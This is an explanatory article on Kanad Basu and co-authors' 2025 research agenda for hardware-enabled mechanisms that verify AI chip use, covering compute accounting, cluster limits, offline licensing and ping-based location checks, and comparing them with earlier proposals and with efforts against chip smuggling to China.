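# Kanad Basu and hardware verification of AI development: its place in compute governance and international agreements

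## What did Kanad Basu and his co-authors propose?

Kanad Basu is a computer engineer at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York State who specializes in chip security. He wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) with Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and seven others. The paper is about how AI chips, the high-performance processors that fill AI data centers, could produce trustworthy evidence of what their owners use them for. It belongs to compute governance, the field concerned with overseeing AI through the chips and data centers it needs. "Compute" means the computing work of training or running an AI system, often counted in arithmetic operations.

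Chips attract regulators because each one sits in one place, where an inspector can count it and its owner can keep others from using it. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and can cross borders unseen. Few firms can make chips. O'Gara and colleagues point to TSMC in manufacturing, Nvidia in design and ASML in manufacturing equipment, and note that the firms in this supply chain are mostly in countries allied with the United States. They also cite an estimate by Heim and Pilz that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. A rule aimed at these AI chips could therefore leave phones and laptops unaffected.

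The case also depends on compute mattering for what AI systems can do. The authors note that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade, and that frontier developers typically used very large numbers of chips, sometimes over 100,000. That trend may not last, and the authors acknowledge that many of their proposed measures would no longer be enough if someone could train a dangerous model on consumer hardware. Nvidia's dominance in chip design may not last either, since Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had all started their own chip projects.

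### Two meanings of "verification"

Basu worked on chip testing before he turned to verifying AI development. His 2012 doctoral thesis at the University of Florida was on post-silicon validation, the testing of a chip after it comes back from the factory, when engineers can no longer see most of the signals inside it. He looked for ways to make more of those signals visible, according to IEEE's *Short Biography of Dr. Kanad Basu*. He then worked at IBM and at Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, and held a research post at New York University. In 2019 he joined the University of Texas at Dallas, where he led the Trustworthy and Intelligent Embedded Systems (TIES) lab. He moved to RPI as an associate professor in fall 2025, according to RPI's *ECSE Welcomes New Faculty Members!* (2025), and RPI has made him director of a cybersecurity institute it is setting up.

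Some of his earlier work uses signals from a chip to judge what its software is doing. Modern processors contain hardware performance counters, registers that tally low-level events such as clock cycles and failed memory look-ups. In *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu trained two classifiers on the counter readings of 300 malicious and 300 harmless programs. The classifiers were right about 76 percent of the time. Once an attacker disguised the readings, the share of flagged programs that really were malicious fell to between 51 and 54 percent, close to chance. Their proposed defense switches at random among many classifiers, each using different counters, and at best it restored accuracy to 99.4 percent of its original level. Other researchers doubt the whole method. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers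 Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) cites a theoretical study by Basu alongside an article presented as "a cautionary tale".

Another of Basu's projects comes closer to checking compliance with a rule. He led a study of 100 mobile apps for children, 72 of which broke a US privacy law, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers create tool for protecting children's online privacy*. His team's tool classified the apps using activity in the phone's hardware.

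Chip engineers normally use "verification" to mean showing that a design meets its specification. In the 2025 paper, it means checking a claim about how chips were used. For example, a developer states how much compute a training run took, and a verifier, who may be a regulator, an auditor or another country, checks the statement. Engineers who test a design are mostly looking for mistakes, which the chip's maker also wants to find. A verifier may have to deal with a chip owner who has physical access to the machine and perhaps a good reason to falsify its reports. Such an owner may be able to compromise a chip that has passed every design test. Design verification is still useful here, because the rest of the evidence depends on small security modules inside the chip, and Basu and his co-authors want mathematical proofs that these modules behave as designed.

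Basu does not appear to have made any statement on AI governance on his own, and the views in the 2025 paper are those of all ten authors. RPI lists the paper among his publications, alongside work on quantum circuits, faults in AI accelerators and the leakage of secrets through a chip's power use.

### A research agenda

The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. O'Gara (Oxford University), Kulp (RAND Corporation and Oregon State University) and Will Hodgkins (Center for AI Safety) are joint first authors. Basu is seventh of the ten authors. In July 2025, O'Gara and colleagues had a ten-minute spotlight slot at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

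For each mechanism, Basu and his co-authors describe a possible design, the ways an opponent might attack it and the questions researchers would have to answer before anyone could rely on it. They did not build or test any devices. They call the results tools that developers and governments "can choose to use (or not use) in the future". Their reason for starting early is that a change to a chip's design can take several years to reach production, and meanwhile factories keep making chips without these functions. They therefore place a high value on any mechanism that could work on chips already in use.

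They call these tools hardware-enabled mechanisms, or HEMs. HEMs are functions built into AI hardware or its firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) that report on or limit how people use the hardware. They could be built into a network card or a switch as well as the AI chip itself. The paper covers four mechanisms. Location verification estimates where a chip is by timing its signed reply to a server. The other three deal with what the chip computes, which chips it works with and how much it may do.

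### Counting a chip's work

Basu and his co-authors call the first of these "verifiable training and inference", where inference means running a model after training. Its simplest form is compute accounting.

1. The chip generates a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the chip. The public key goes into a registry where a verifier can look it up.
2. While the chip works, a protected meter counts clock cycles, arithmetic operations or some other measure of activity.
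3. A security module on the chip signs the count with the private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key.

The signed count is an attestation, a statement about a device's state or activity that only that device could have signed. If the signature is valid, the verifier knows which chip the count came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. A valid signature doesn't show that the count was correct, because the security module would also sign a false count. The meter therefore needs as much protection as the signing key.

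AI chips already have performance counters, the same kind of register that Basu's malware detectors read, but a user can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues want secure meters that a user cannot reset, and monotonic counters, which only go up and keep their value when the power goes off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it writes too slowly and wears out too quickly to record every operation an AI chip performs. They suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that stores just enough energy to save the last value if the power fails. To count rare events, the chip could permanently burn a tiny fuse for each one.

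A more ambitious version of the scheme uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose programs and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Cloud companies use TEEs to run customers' software without seeing their data. A TEE could collect the meter readings, but the authors are not sure it is necessary. The extra encryption may slow the chip, and a simple signing module with a good meter might be enough.

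TEEs are more useful when the verifier wants to know what a chip computed as well as how much. For example, an auditor may want to run a safety test on a model without revealing the questions, in case the developer trains the model to pass. The developer, in turn, may not want to hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Running the test inside a TEE could keep each side's secrets hidden from the other. Developers could use the same method to show that they had trained on certain data or avoided certain data. This is harder for larger training runs because developers split a large model across many chips, only some of which receive the training data, and the verifier would have to know which ones to check. Existing TEEs are also designed for operators who do not physically attack the machine, and a verifier cannot count on that.

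Workload classification falls between counting and full inspection. It uses outward signs to decide whether a group of chips is training a large model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. A frontier training run has a recognizable profile, in which thousands of chips work near a steady peak and exchange data in regular patterns. A person could write rules to spot this profile, or a classifier could learn it. The malware experiments give some reason for caution, since a classifier that works on honest data can fail once someone sets out to fool it. But a job that occupies a whole data center for a month is harder to hide than malware, which is small and can sit among ordinary programs. Basu and his co-authors include among their open questions how well a classifier would hold up against a determined developer.

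### From one chip to a training run

A reporting rule shows what such counts would be for. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to tell the US government about any AI system that they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100 in a well-run training job. Then:

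100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

The developer crosses the threshold in the fifth week. After 29 days, the meter on a single chip from that run reads 10²¹, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. A chip in an eight-chip university server, running just as hard for the same 29 days, would sign the same number, although the server's total would be only 8 × 10²¹. The verifier can therefore learn almost nothing about the size of the run from one chip's count. Adding up many counts helps only if the list of chips is complete. If half the chips were missing from the report, the total would be 5 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold, even though every signature in it was genuine.

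For this reason O'Gara and colleagues add verifiable cluster configuration, a way for a verifier to learn which chips worked together. It is feasible with current training methods because the chips in a large run must exchange data over very fast connections, which a verifier could check. The authors add that a regulator with legal authority could also use these connections to limit the size of a cluster if it saw a serious enough risk, and they describe two forms of limit.

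In the **fixed set**, a manufacturer assembles a group of chips into a pod. The chips communicate at full speed inside the pod, but links to anything outside are so slow that joining several pods into one large training machine is difficult. Each chip tests for changes, such as altered firmware or an unfamiliar neighboring chip, and stops working if it finds one. Chips in big clusters fail often enough that operators have to keep replacing them, and the authors do not yet know how a pod could accept a replacement securely.

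The **adjustable cap** does not use pods. Every chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and connects to no more than a set number of partners. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change that number. Based on the figures above, a developer limited to 1,000 connected chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The developer could still run finished models and train smaller ones, which makes a cap more attractive than a ban.

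It is less clear which part of a data center should enforce either limit. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but the operator controls that software, and it varies between data centers. A chip or a network switch would be harder to interfere with, but it can monitor little beyond the devices plugged into it. The authors' most promising answer is to encrypt all traffic leaving an AI chip. Two chips could then work together only if both held the right keys, so whoever issued the keys would decide how large a cluster could grow. Developers might want the encryption anyway, since it would stop a thief from copying a model's weights off the wires. When the authors wrote, the H100 had dedicated circuits to encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, and they expected its faster chip-to-chip links would need similar ones. If chipmakers left those out, chips could challenge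 each other at random moments to prove their identities, which the authors think would be less secure.

All of this assumes that large training runs will keep needing fast connections. Researchers are already learning to train models across distant sites with much less communication, and as they improve, a verifier will be able to learn less from the pattern of connections. The authors expect this change to do less damage to mechanisms that work on each chip separately, such as licensing.

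### Offline licensing

Offline licensing would make a chip's full performance depend on a digital license, which is separate from the legal license an exporter needs to ship the chip. A meter measures the chip's work, the digital license sets how much work the chip may do, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when that allowance runs out. The licensing is "offline" because the chip checks the license itself and needs no connection to the issuer while it works.

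Licensing reverses the roles in compute accounting, where the chip signs and the regulator checks. The issuer, which might be a regulator, writes a license containing an amount of work, the ID of one chip and a license number, and signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot change. Before accepting a license, it checks the signature to detect forgeries, the device ID to stop the owner from using one license on many chips, and the license number, which rises with each new license, to stop the owner from reloading an old one. The chip then runs until the meter reaches the licensed amount. After that, depending on the design, it shuts down, slows down or loses one ability, such as fast memory transfer, until a new license arrives.

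James Petrie, one of the ten authors, had earlier argued for metering clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify. But a cycle count rises even when the chip is doing nothing useful, so it gives only an upper bound on the number of operations. O'Gara and colleagues see a case for metering several quantities at once, so that an attacker would have to falsify them all and a regulator could adapt if training methods changed.

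The size of each license is another open question. At the earlier figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a license for 10²⁰ operations lasts a little under three days. The 29-day run would use ten licenses per chip, a million in all, and any delay at the issuer could halt it. Licenses ten times as large would cut the number to 100,000, but a stolen chip with a fresh license could then run for a month before it slowed down. An owner might also save up licenses and use them together. As a remedy, the authors propose a secure clock on the chip so that licenses can expire.

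Companies already sell similar hardware. Basu and his co-authors cite Intel On Demand, which charges customers to unlock certain processor functions, and Secure Boot, which keeps a computer from starting if its firmware lacks a valid signature. These precedents make licensing the easiest of the three mechanisms to imagine on existing chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that a minimal version could arrive as a firmware update within a year. The estimate holds only for chips that can verify their firmware, prevent a return to older versions and store data securely with the power off. Petrie describes these features as relatively common.

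Licensing also gives the issuer more power than the other mechanisms give a verifier, because whoever signs the licenses can throttle the chips. O'Gara and colleagues reserve licensing for cases where the risks justify it or the chip's owner is hard to trust. They leave it to policy-makers to decide who should issue licenses, and suggest that engineers could help by designing a system that requires several parties, including several governments, to provide a license together.

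## How does their paper differ from other plans for checking AI chips?

Most of the mechanisms in the 2025 paper had already been published when its authors met in August 2024. The earlier plans differ in purpose, from arms control to freer chip exports, and in whom the parties must trust.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way for governments to confirm that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google DeepMind.) The method would not reveal a developer's data or model to the verifier. The rules might cover the training data or the model's score on a test as well as the amount of compute, so a count of operations would not be enough, and Shavit's plan uses the model's weights as evidence.

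1. At random moments, firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that matches only that data, and saves the hash where the owner cannot alter it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, examine them for tampering and read the hashes.
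4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript of a training run that would have led to those weights. The verifier checks the transcript and learns from it whether the run broke a rule.

The last step is the hardest. A false transcript is unlikely to lead to exactly the right weights, but a verifier who repeated the whole run to check would need as much compute as the developer used. Even if the transcript were true, the repeat would probably not give identical weights. Shavit therefore needs a test that uses less compute and protects the developer's secrets, but leaves its design as an open problem.

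Shavit expects that an owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's security features, but that most such attacks leave damage an inspector would notice. The verifier has to trust the chipmaker, which signs the logging firmware, and needs a reliable record of who owns every chip. Without that record, an owner could train on chips that inspectors did not know about.

A simplified example shows why inspectors can leave most chips alone. Suppose 1 percent of a company's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, and inspectors check 300 chips at random. Their chance of finding at least one with evidence is:

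1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95 percent

The calculation assumes that the 300 checks are independent and that each has a 1 percent chance of finding evidence. This is nearly right if inspectors draw chips at random from a large stock, but wrong if the owner can influence which chips they see. The calculation also assumes that inspectors never overlook evidence. If only 0.1 percent of the chips held evidence, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach the same confidence.

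Shavit's own formula starts from the size of the run. When the monitoring period is as long as the run, it reduces to:

s ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q), where q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

Here s is the number of chips to check in each period of T days, and p is the desired chance of detection. H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number one chip can perform in a day, and C is the number of chips in the stock. The first part of q is the smallest share of the stock that could finish the run in time. The second part is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one copy of its weights, given an average of f copies a day. At one copy every ten days, that chance is 95 percent over a month.

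Shavit applied the formula to a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 1,300 of them for 30 days, or roughly one in 8,000. To catch it with 90 percent probability, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year, or about 2.3 percent of the total. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

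Bigger runs are much easier to catch because they leave evidence on more chips. With ten million H100s, catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, would take about 6,000 checks a year. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 2.4 million checks a year.

The formula covers only runs that reach twice the legal threshold, because a copy of the weights from before a run crosses that threshold doesn't prove a violation. A regulator could allow for this by setting the detection threshold at half the legal one. A more serious problem is that AI chips also do unrelated work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish it from AI training. Until someone finds one, verifiers would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only those the owner had opened to monitoring.

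### Licenses for exported chips

Inspections find a violation after it has happened. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is mainly about stopping exported chips from working for people who shouldn't have them. CNAS thought US export controls were hard to enforce, and that controls broad enough to succeed would hurt American chip firms.

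In the CNAS design, each high-performance data-center chip contains a hardened security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware and software are valid and up to date. If the terms of sale require an operating license, the module also blocks the chip when the license isn't current. The manufacturer or a regulator issues the license and renews it periodically, and could deny renewal if the buyer had obtained the chip illegally or refused to take part in a legally required verification. Compulsory updates would also let the manufacturer fix security holes in chips it had already sold. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the same chips could sign claims about how much they had computed or which data they had used.

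The owner has to trust whoever issues the licenses, and the issuer has to trust that the security module can resist an owner with physical access to it. CNAS expected securing the module against its owner to be the main technical problem. AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of the necessary features, but had mostly not designed them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. CNAS suggested starting with a simple license in a firmware update for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling. The next step would be packaging that shows signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors could visit. CNAS estimated that leading firms could provide adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. To persuade them, it proposed that the Commerce Department promise access to export markets in return for agreed security features.

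In December 2024, CNAS followed its January report with a shorter working paper for policy-makers, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. It adopted the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms", as Basu and his co-authors later would, and presented three separate tools, where the January report had centered on one architecture. The tools were location verification, offline licensing and "bandwidth bottlenecking", which is much like the adjustable cap in the 2025 paper, with the exporter setting the limit. CNAS considered country-level location checks ready for immediate use and wanted public research money for the harder mechanisms. It also gave more attention to privacy, warning about the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a built-in back door for government officials.

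*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, addresses a narrower question. Its subtitle, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions for exempting chips from two export-control categories. The Commerce Department had asked for such ideas in October 2023. According to CNAS, it wanted hardware that could limit the training of large AI models and suggested that it could exempt such hardware from the controls.

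The RAND team's two main ideas, offline licensing and the fixed set (the factory-assembled pod with slow links to the outside), suit different sales. Offline licensing keeps the buyer dependent on the issuer, who must keep supplying licenses for years. With a fixed set, the exporter needs no continuing relationship with the buyer, but relies on the manufacturer to have assembled the pod correctly and on the chips to detect changes. The buyer can run any workload that fits inside the pod.

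Kulp and colleagues also listed which measurements would reveal which kinds of work, and O'Gara and colleagues adapt that list. Heavy traffic on the fast links between chips suggests that a model is spread across many of them. Traffic on the slower connection to the server's main processor may come from loading training data or saving a copy of the model. Clock cycles and energy use show only how busy the hardware is.

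### A second processor in a sealed case

Export licensing leaves the seller's side in charge, while flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are for parties who would not accept rules that any one of them could change alone. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. An interim report appeared in 2024, and a three-part report dated April 2025 followed, with funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

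A flexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the chip's work and checks it against a set of rules. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the chip and the processor. All the checking happens inside the case, so the developer's code and data can stay there too. Only a signed result has to leave, such as a statement that a model used less than a certain amount of compute. If someone breaks into the case, the device wipes its signing key, and in a stricter version it also destroys the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

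Blocking is optional, so the owner could use the guarantee processor only to prove claims, or a group of states could require it to stop any work that breaks their rules. Changing the rules requires signatures from an agreed number of parties, such as three out of five, so that no single party can tighten or remove a restriction. The devices might also stop working unless they receive an update every three months or so, which would give anyone able to withhold updates power over the chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that withholding an update could also require joint approval.

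The owners would also need assurance that the guarantee processor was not spying on them. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result.

In their preferred design, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data enters or leaves the AI chip. The verifier then does not have to rely on the AI chip's own reports of what it sent and received, but the interlock has to keep up with a very fast chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast chip-to-chip links would take about 3 percent of its computing power. This estimate is also useful for the 2025 paper, in which encrypted links are the most promising way to limit a cluster.

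Their most detailed example is a method for counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) across many chips. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back, along with the running total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 operations between them.

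Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a list with a separate entry for every chip:

| Step | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | empty |
| A sends its result and its list to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result and its list to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

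When the interlock receives a list, it adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher number for each chip already on it. The sum is then 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips normally exchange.

Simple compute accounting can fail when a developer's reports are incomplete. The flexHEG scheme helps by sending the compute count along with the data, so the list includes any chip that contributed to the model, even if the developer doesn't mention it. The list leaves out work whose results a chip never sent on, such as failed attempts to generate training data.

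Data from outside the cluster could still hide earlier computation. The system would record a hash of this data, and an auditor could inspect a sample to confirm that people had produced it. Alternatively, the system could delay the use of large amounts of outside data. Petrie and Aarne consider a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, with a three-month delay before another run can use the results. They estimate that a developer would then need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by joining runs.

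### Prototypes and funding

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but a fully integrated version could not arrive that soon. They estimate one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI. A chipmaker that started in April 2025 would therefore finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Fitting a guarantee processor to existing machines would be quicker. The most likely place for it is the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which data-center operators can replace.

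By April 2025 there was one flexHEG prototype, which measured a chip's power use in fine detail. Power readings can help identify a workload and are hard to falsify without physical changes, but a device that takes them is still far from a sealed processor that enforces rules. Secure enclosures exist for other equipment. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard, and all four protect cryptographic equipment. An enclosure for a single Nvidia B200 chip would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat.

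Philanthropists have paid for much of the early work. In the second half of 2024, Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson backed a round of grants for flexHEG research, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Longterm Wiki lists a $500,000 grant from Tallinn to Saturn Data that year for prototypes. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, has also run a *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed.

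One of the flexHEG authors has since asked for considerably more. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, proposes a three-year program costing about $30 million. The program would aim for a prototype that works in realistic conditions, level 5 or 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale. Chip companies would then have to turn the prototype into a product.

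Work on the underlying components is easier to justify commercially. Cloud customers, for example, want confidential computing for their own protection, because it keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor uses it. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft on the subject, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026). But confidential computing may not be enough for a verifier. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia did not claim that its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

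### What the 2025 paper takes over and adds

O'Gara and colleagues credit these earlier plans. They take the idea of signed TEE reports from CNAS and cite Shavit's saved weights as another way to monitor training. They take the fixed set and licensing from RAND, though Petrie had already worked out a specific design for licensing. The idea of limiting clusters through encrypted links comes from the flexHEG interim report.

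Some people also worked on more than one of these publications. Kulp led the RAND report and is a joint first author of the 2025 paper. Petrie worked on flexHEG and is the fourth author of the 2025 paper. Onni Aarne worked on both the January 2024 CNAS report and flexHEG, and the flexHEG team thanks Kulp and Hodgkins for their comments. Agreement among these publications that a mechanism is feasible is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

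Basu and the other hardware-security specialists contribute most on physical tampering. Much of the research on it concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power. AI chips draw hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package, so O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to retest the known protections on them. They suggest beginning with FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure, if chipmakers will not cooperate.

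One protection the paper discusses makes a chip's secret key depend on its case. No two cases are manufactured exactly alike, and a circuit can measure the differences and derive a key from them. Opening the case changes the measurements, so the key is lost even if the power is off. The paper cites 2018 research on such enclosures by Vincent Immler, one of its ten authors. Its other suggestions include using radio waves to detect changes inside the case and using components that do not work with unfamiliar parts.

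False alarms are another concern. If each case gave one only once in a hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. That would be a nuisance if each alarm only called an inspector, but few developers would accept it if each alarm destroyed a chip.

Petrie and Aarne cover much of the same ground, including keys that depend on the case. The clearer difference is that their proposal, FlexHEG, is a single system that could enforce many rules once built. O'Gara and colleagues treat each mechanism separately, so a government could adopt location checks or compute accounting without waiting for the rest.

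| Plan | What the verifier checks | Report or block? | New silicon? | Who must be trusted? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Whether saved weights match a training transcript | Report | Not for chips with suitable security features | Chipmaker, inspectors, keepers of the ownership record | Design with open problems |
| CNAS | Firmware, license and claims about use | Both | For the full security module; firmware for an early version | License issuer, chipmaker | Many components on sale; no complete system |
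| Kulp and colleagues (RAND) | Licensed amount of work; membership of a pod | Block | Depends on the design | License issuer or pod manufacturer | Design; similar commercial licensing exists |
| Petrie and Aarne (flexHEG) | Any rule the guarantee processor can test | Report, with blocking optional | For the integrated version; add-ons possible | An agreed number of rule-setters; makers of the processor and case | Power-measuring prototype |
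| O'Gara and colleagues | Work done, cluster, location or license | Report or block, by mechanism | Varies; preference for existing chips | Chipmaker and verifier; license issuer where there is one | Research agenda |

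## Can a chip's location be verified, and should US law require it?

Of the mechanisms in the 2025 paper, location verification has come closest to becoming law. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly got around them. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some means of checking that they haven't been diverted.

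### Timing a signed reply

O'Gara and colleagues describe a challenge-response method, now usually called ping-based location verification.

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
4. The verifier converts the delay into a distance and repeats the measurement from other servers.

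Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is:

10 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably closer than its response time suggests, because cables rarely run straight, networks get congested, and the chip takes a moment to sign its reply.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is more than 1,900 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hainan and the mainland. The chip could still be outside Singapore, because all of peninsular Malaysia and part of Indonesia are also within 1,000 km. A second server, 1,400 km from the first, could narrow the area. If it gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km of it and must be where the two circles overlap, in a lens about 400 km thick and 1,100 km long. More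 servers could reduce this area.

Location is harder to verify for chips near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a chip would have to reply to a server there within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out being in China, which leaves little room for ordinary network delay. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using satellite links in such places, although the owner would have to install an antenna and someone would have to pay for the service. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At fiber speed, 20 miles adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip.

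Converting delay to distance requires sound calibration. If a signal took a faster route than the verifier assumed, the chip would seem closer than it is. A cautious verifier could instead assume that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which nothing can exceed. The chip in the example would then be within 1,500 km of Singapore, still well short of Hainan. Other researchers have fitted more elaborate formulas to past measurements. These narrow the area where the chip could be, but they can be wrong if the network has changed or someone has interfered with the calibration.

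An owner gains little by delaying a reply. The authors suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted country if the measurements cannot rule that out. They worry more about replies that seem too fast, and recommend taking many measurements from many well-protected servers. They also cite a protocol that still works when some servers have been compromised. Adding servers would not help if the owner could extract the chip's signing key, because a valid signature would no longer prove that the reply came from that chip.

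The paper's open questions include whether the method would work in secure data centers that have no internet connection and whether it would scale to millions of chips. Even a perfect measurement would give only the chip's position, not who was using it or for what purpose.

### How many chips reach China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an unsourced estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

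Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explains in the same article why such figures are uncertain. The more than ten smuggling schemes exposed by federal indictments and press investigations set a minimum. Epoch AI, a research group, and CNAS have built statistical models on those cases, but such models also depend on an assumption about how much smuggling has gone undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90 percent is hidden. The same cases can therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of five, so 450,000 is best read as a rough indication of scale.

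Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his prepared testimony, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

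That denial is hard to check because Nvidia often does not deal with the final user. A chip may pass from a server manufacturer to a distributor and then a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, where American officials have less power to intervene. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, relies on trade records, intelligence, tips and some visits to buyers.

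### Pinging compared with inspection

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen sorted the alternatives into five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, pinging, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and pinging met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

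The CSET team then compared pinging with physical inspection in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modeling the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging, which is unsurprising because a server can ping the same chip again for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel. Because this held in every scenario, the preference for pinging doesn't depend on one optimistic guess about costs. But the scenarios use modeled smuggling, and nobody knows how much smuggling actually occurs.

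Feldgoise told Tavenner that pinging has "serious limitations". It produces leads for investigators and makes smuggling more expensive, but he thinks no one can know exactly how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. He doesn't expect any enforcement system to stop smuggling completely, and thinks BIS should aim to break up the large rings. CSET recommends supplementing pinging with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

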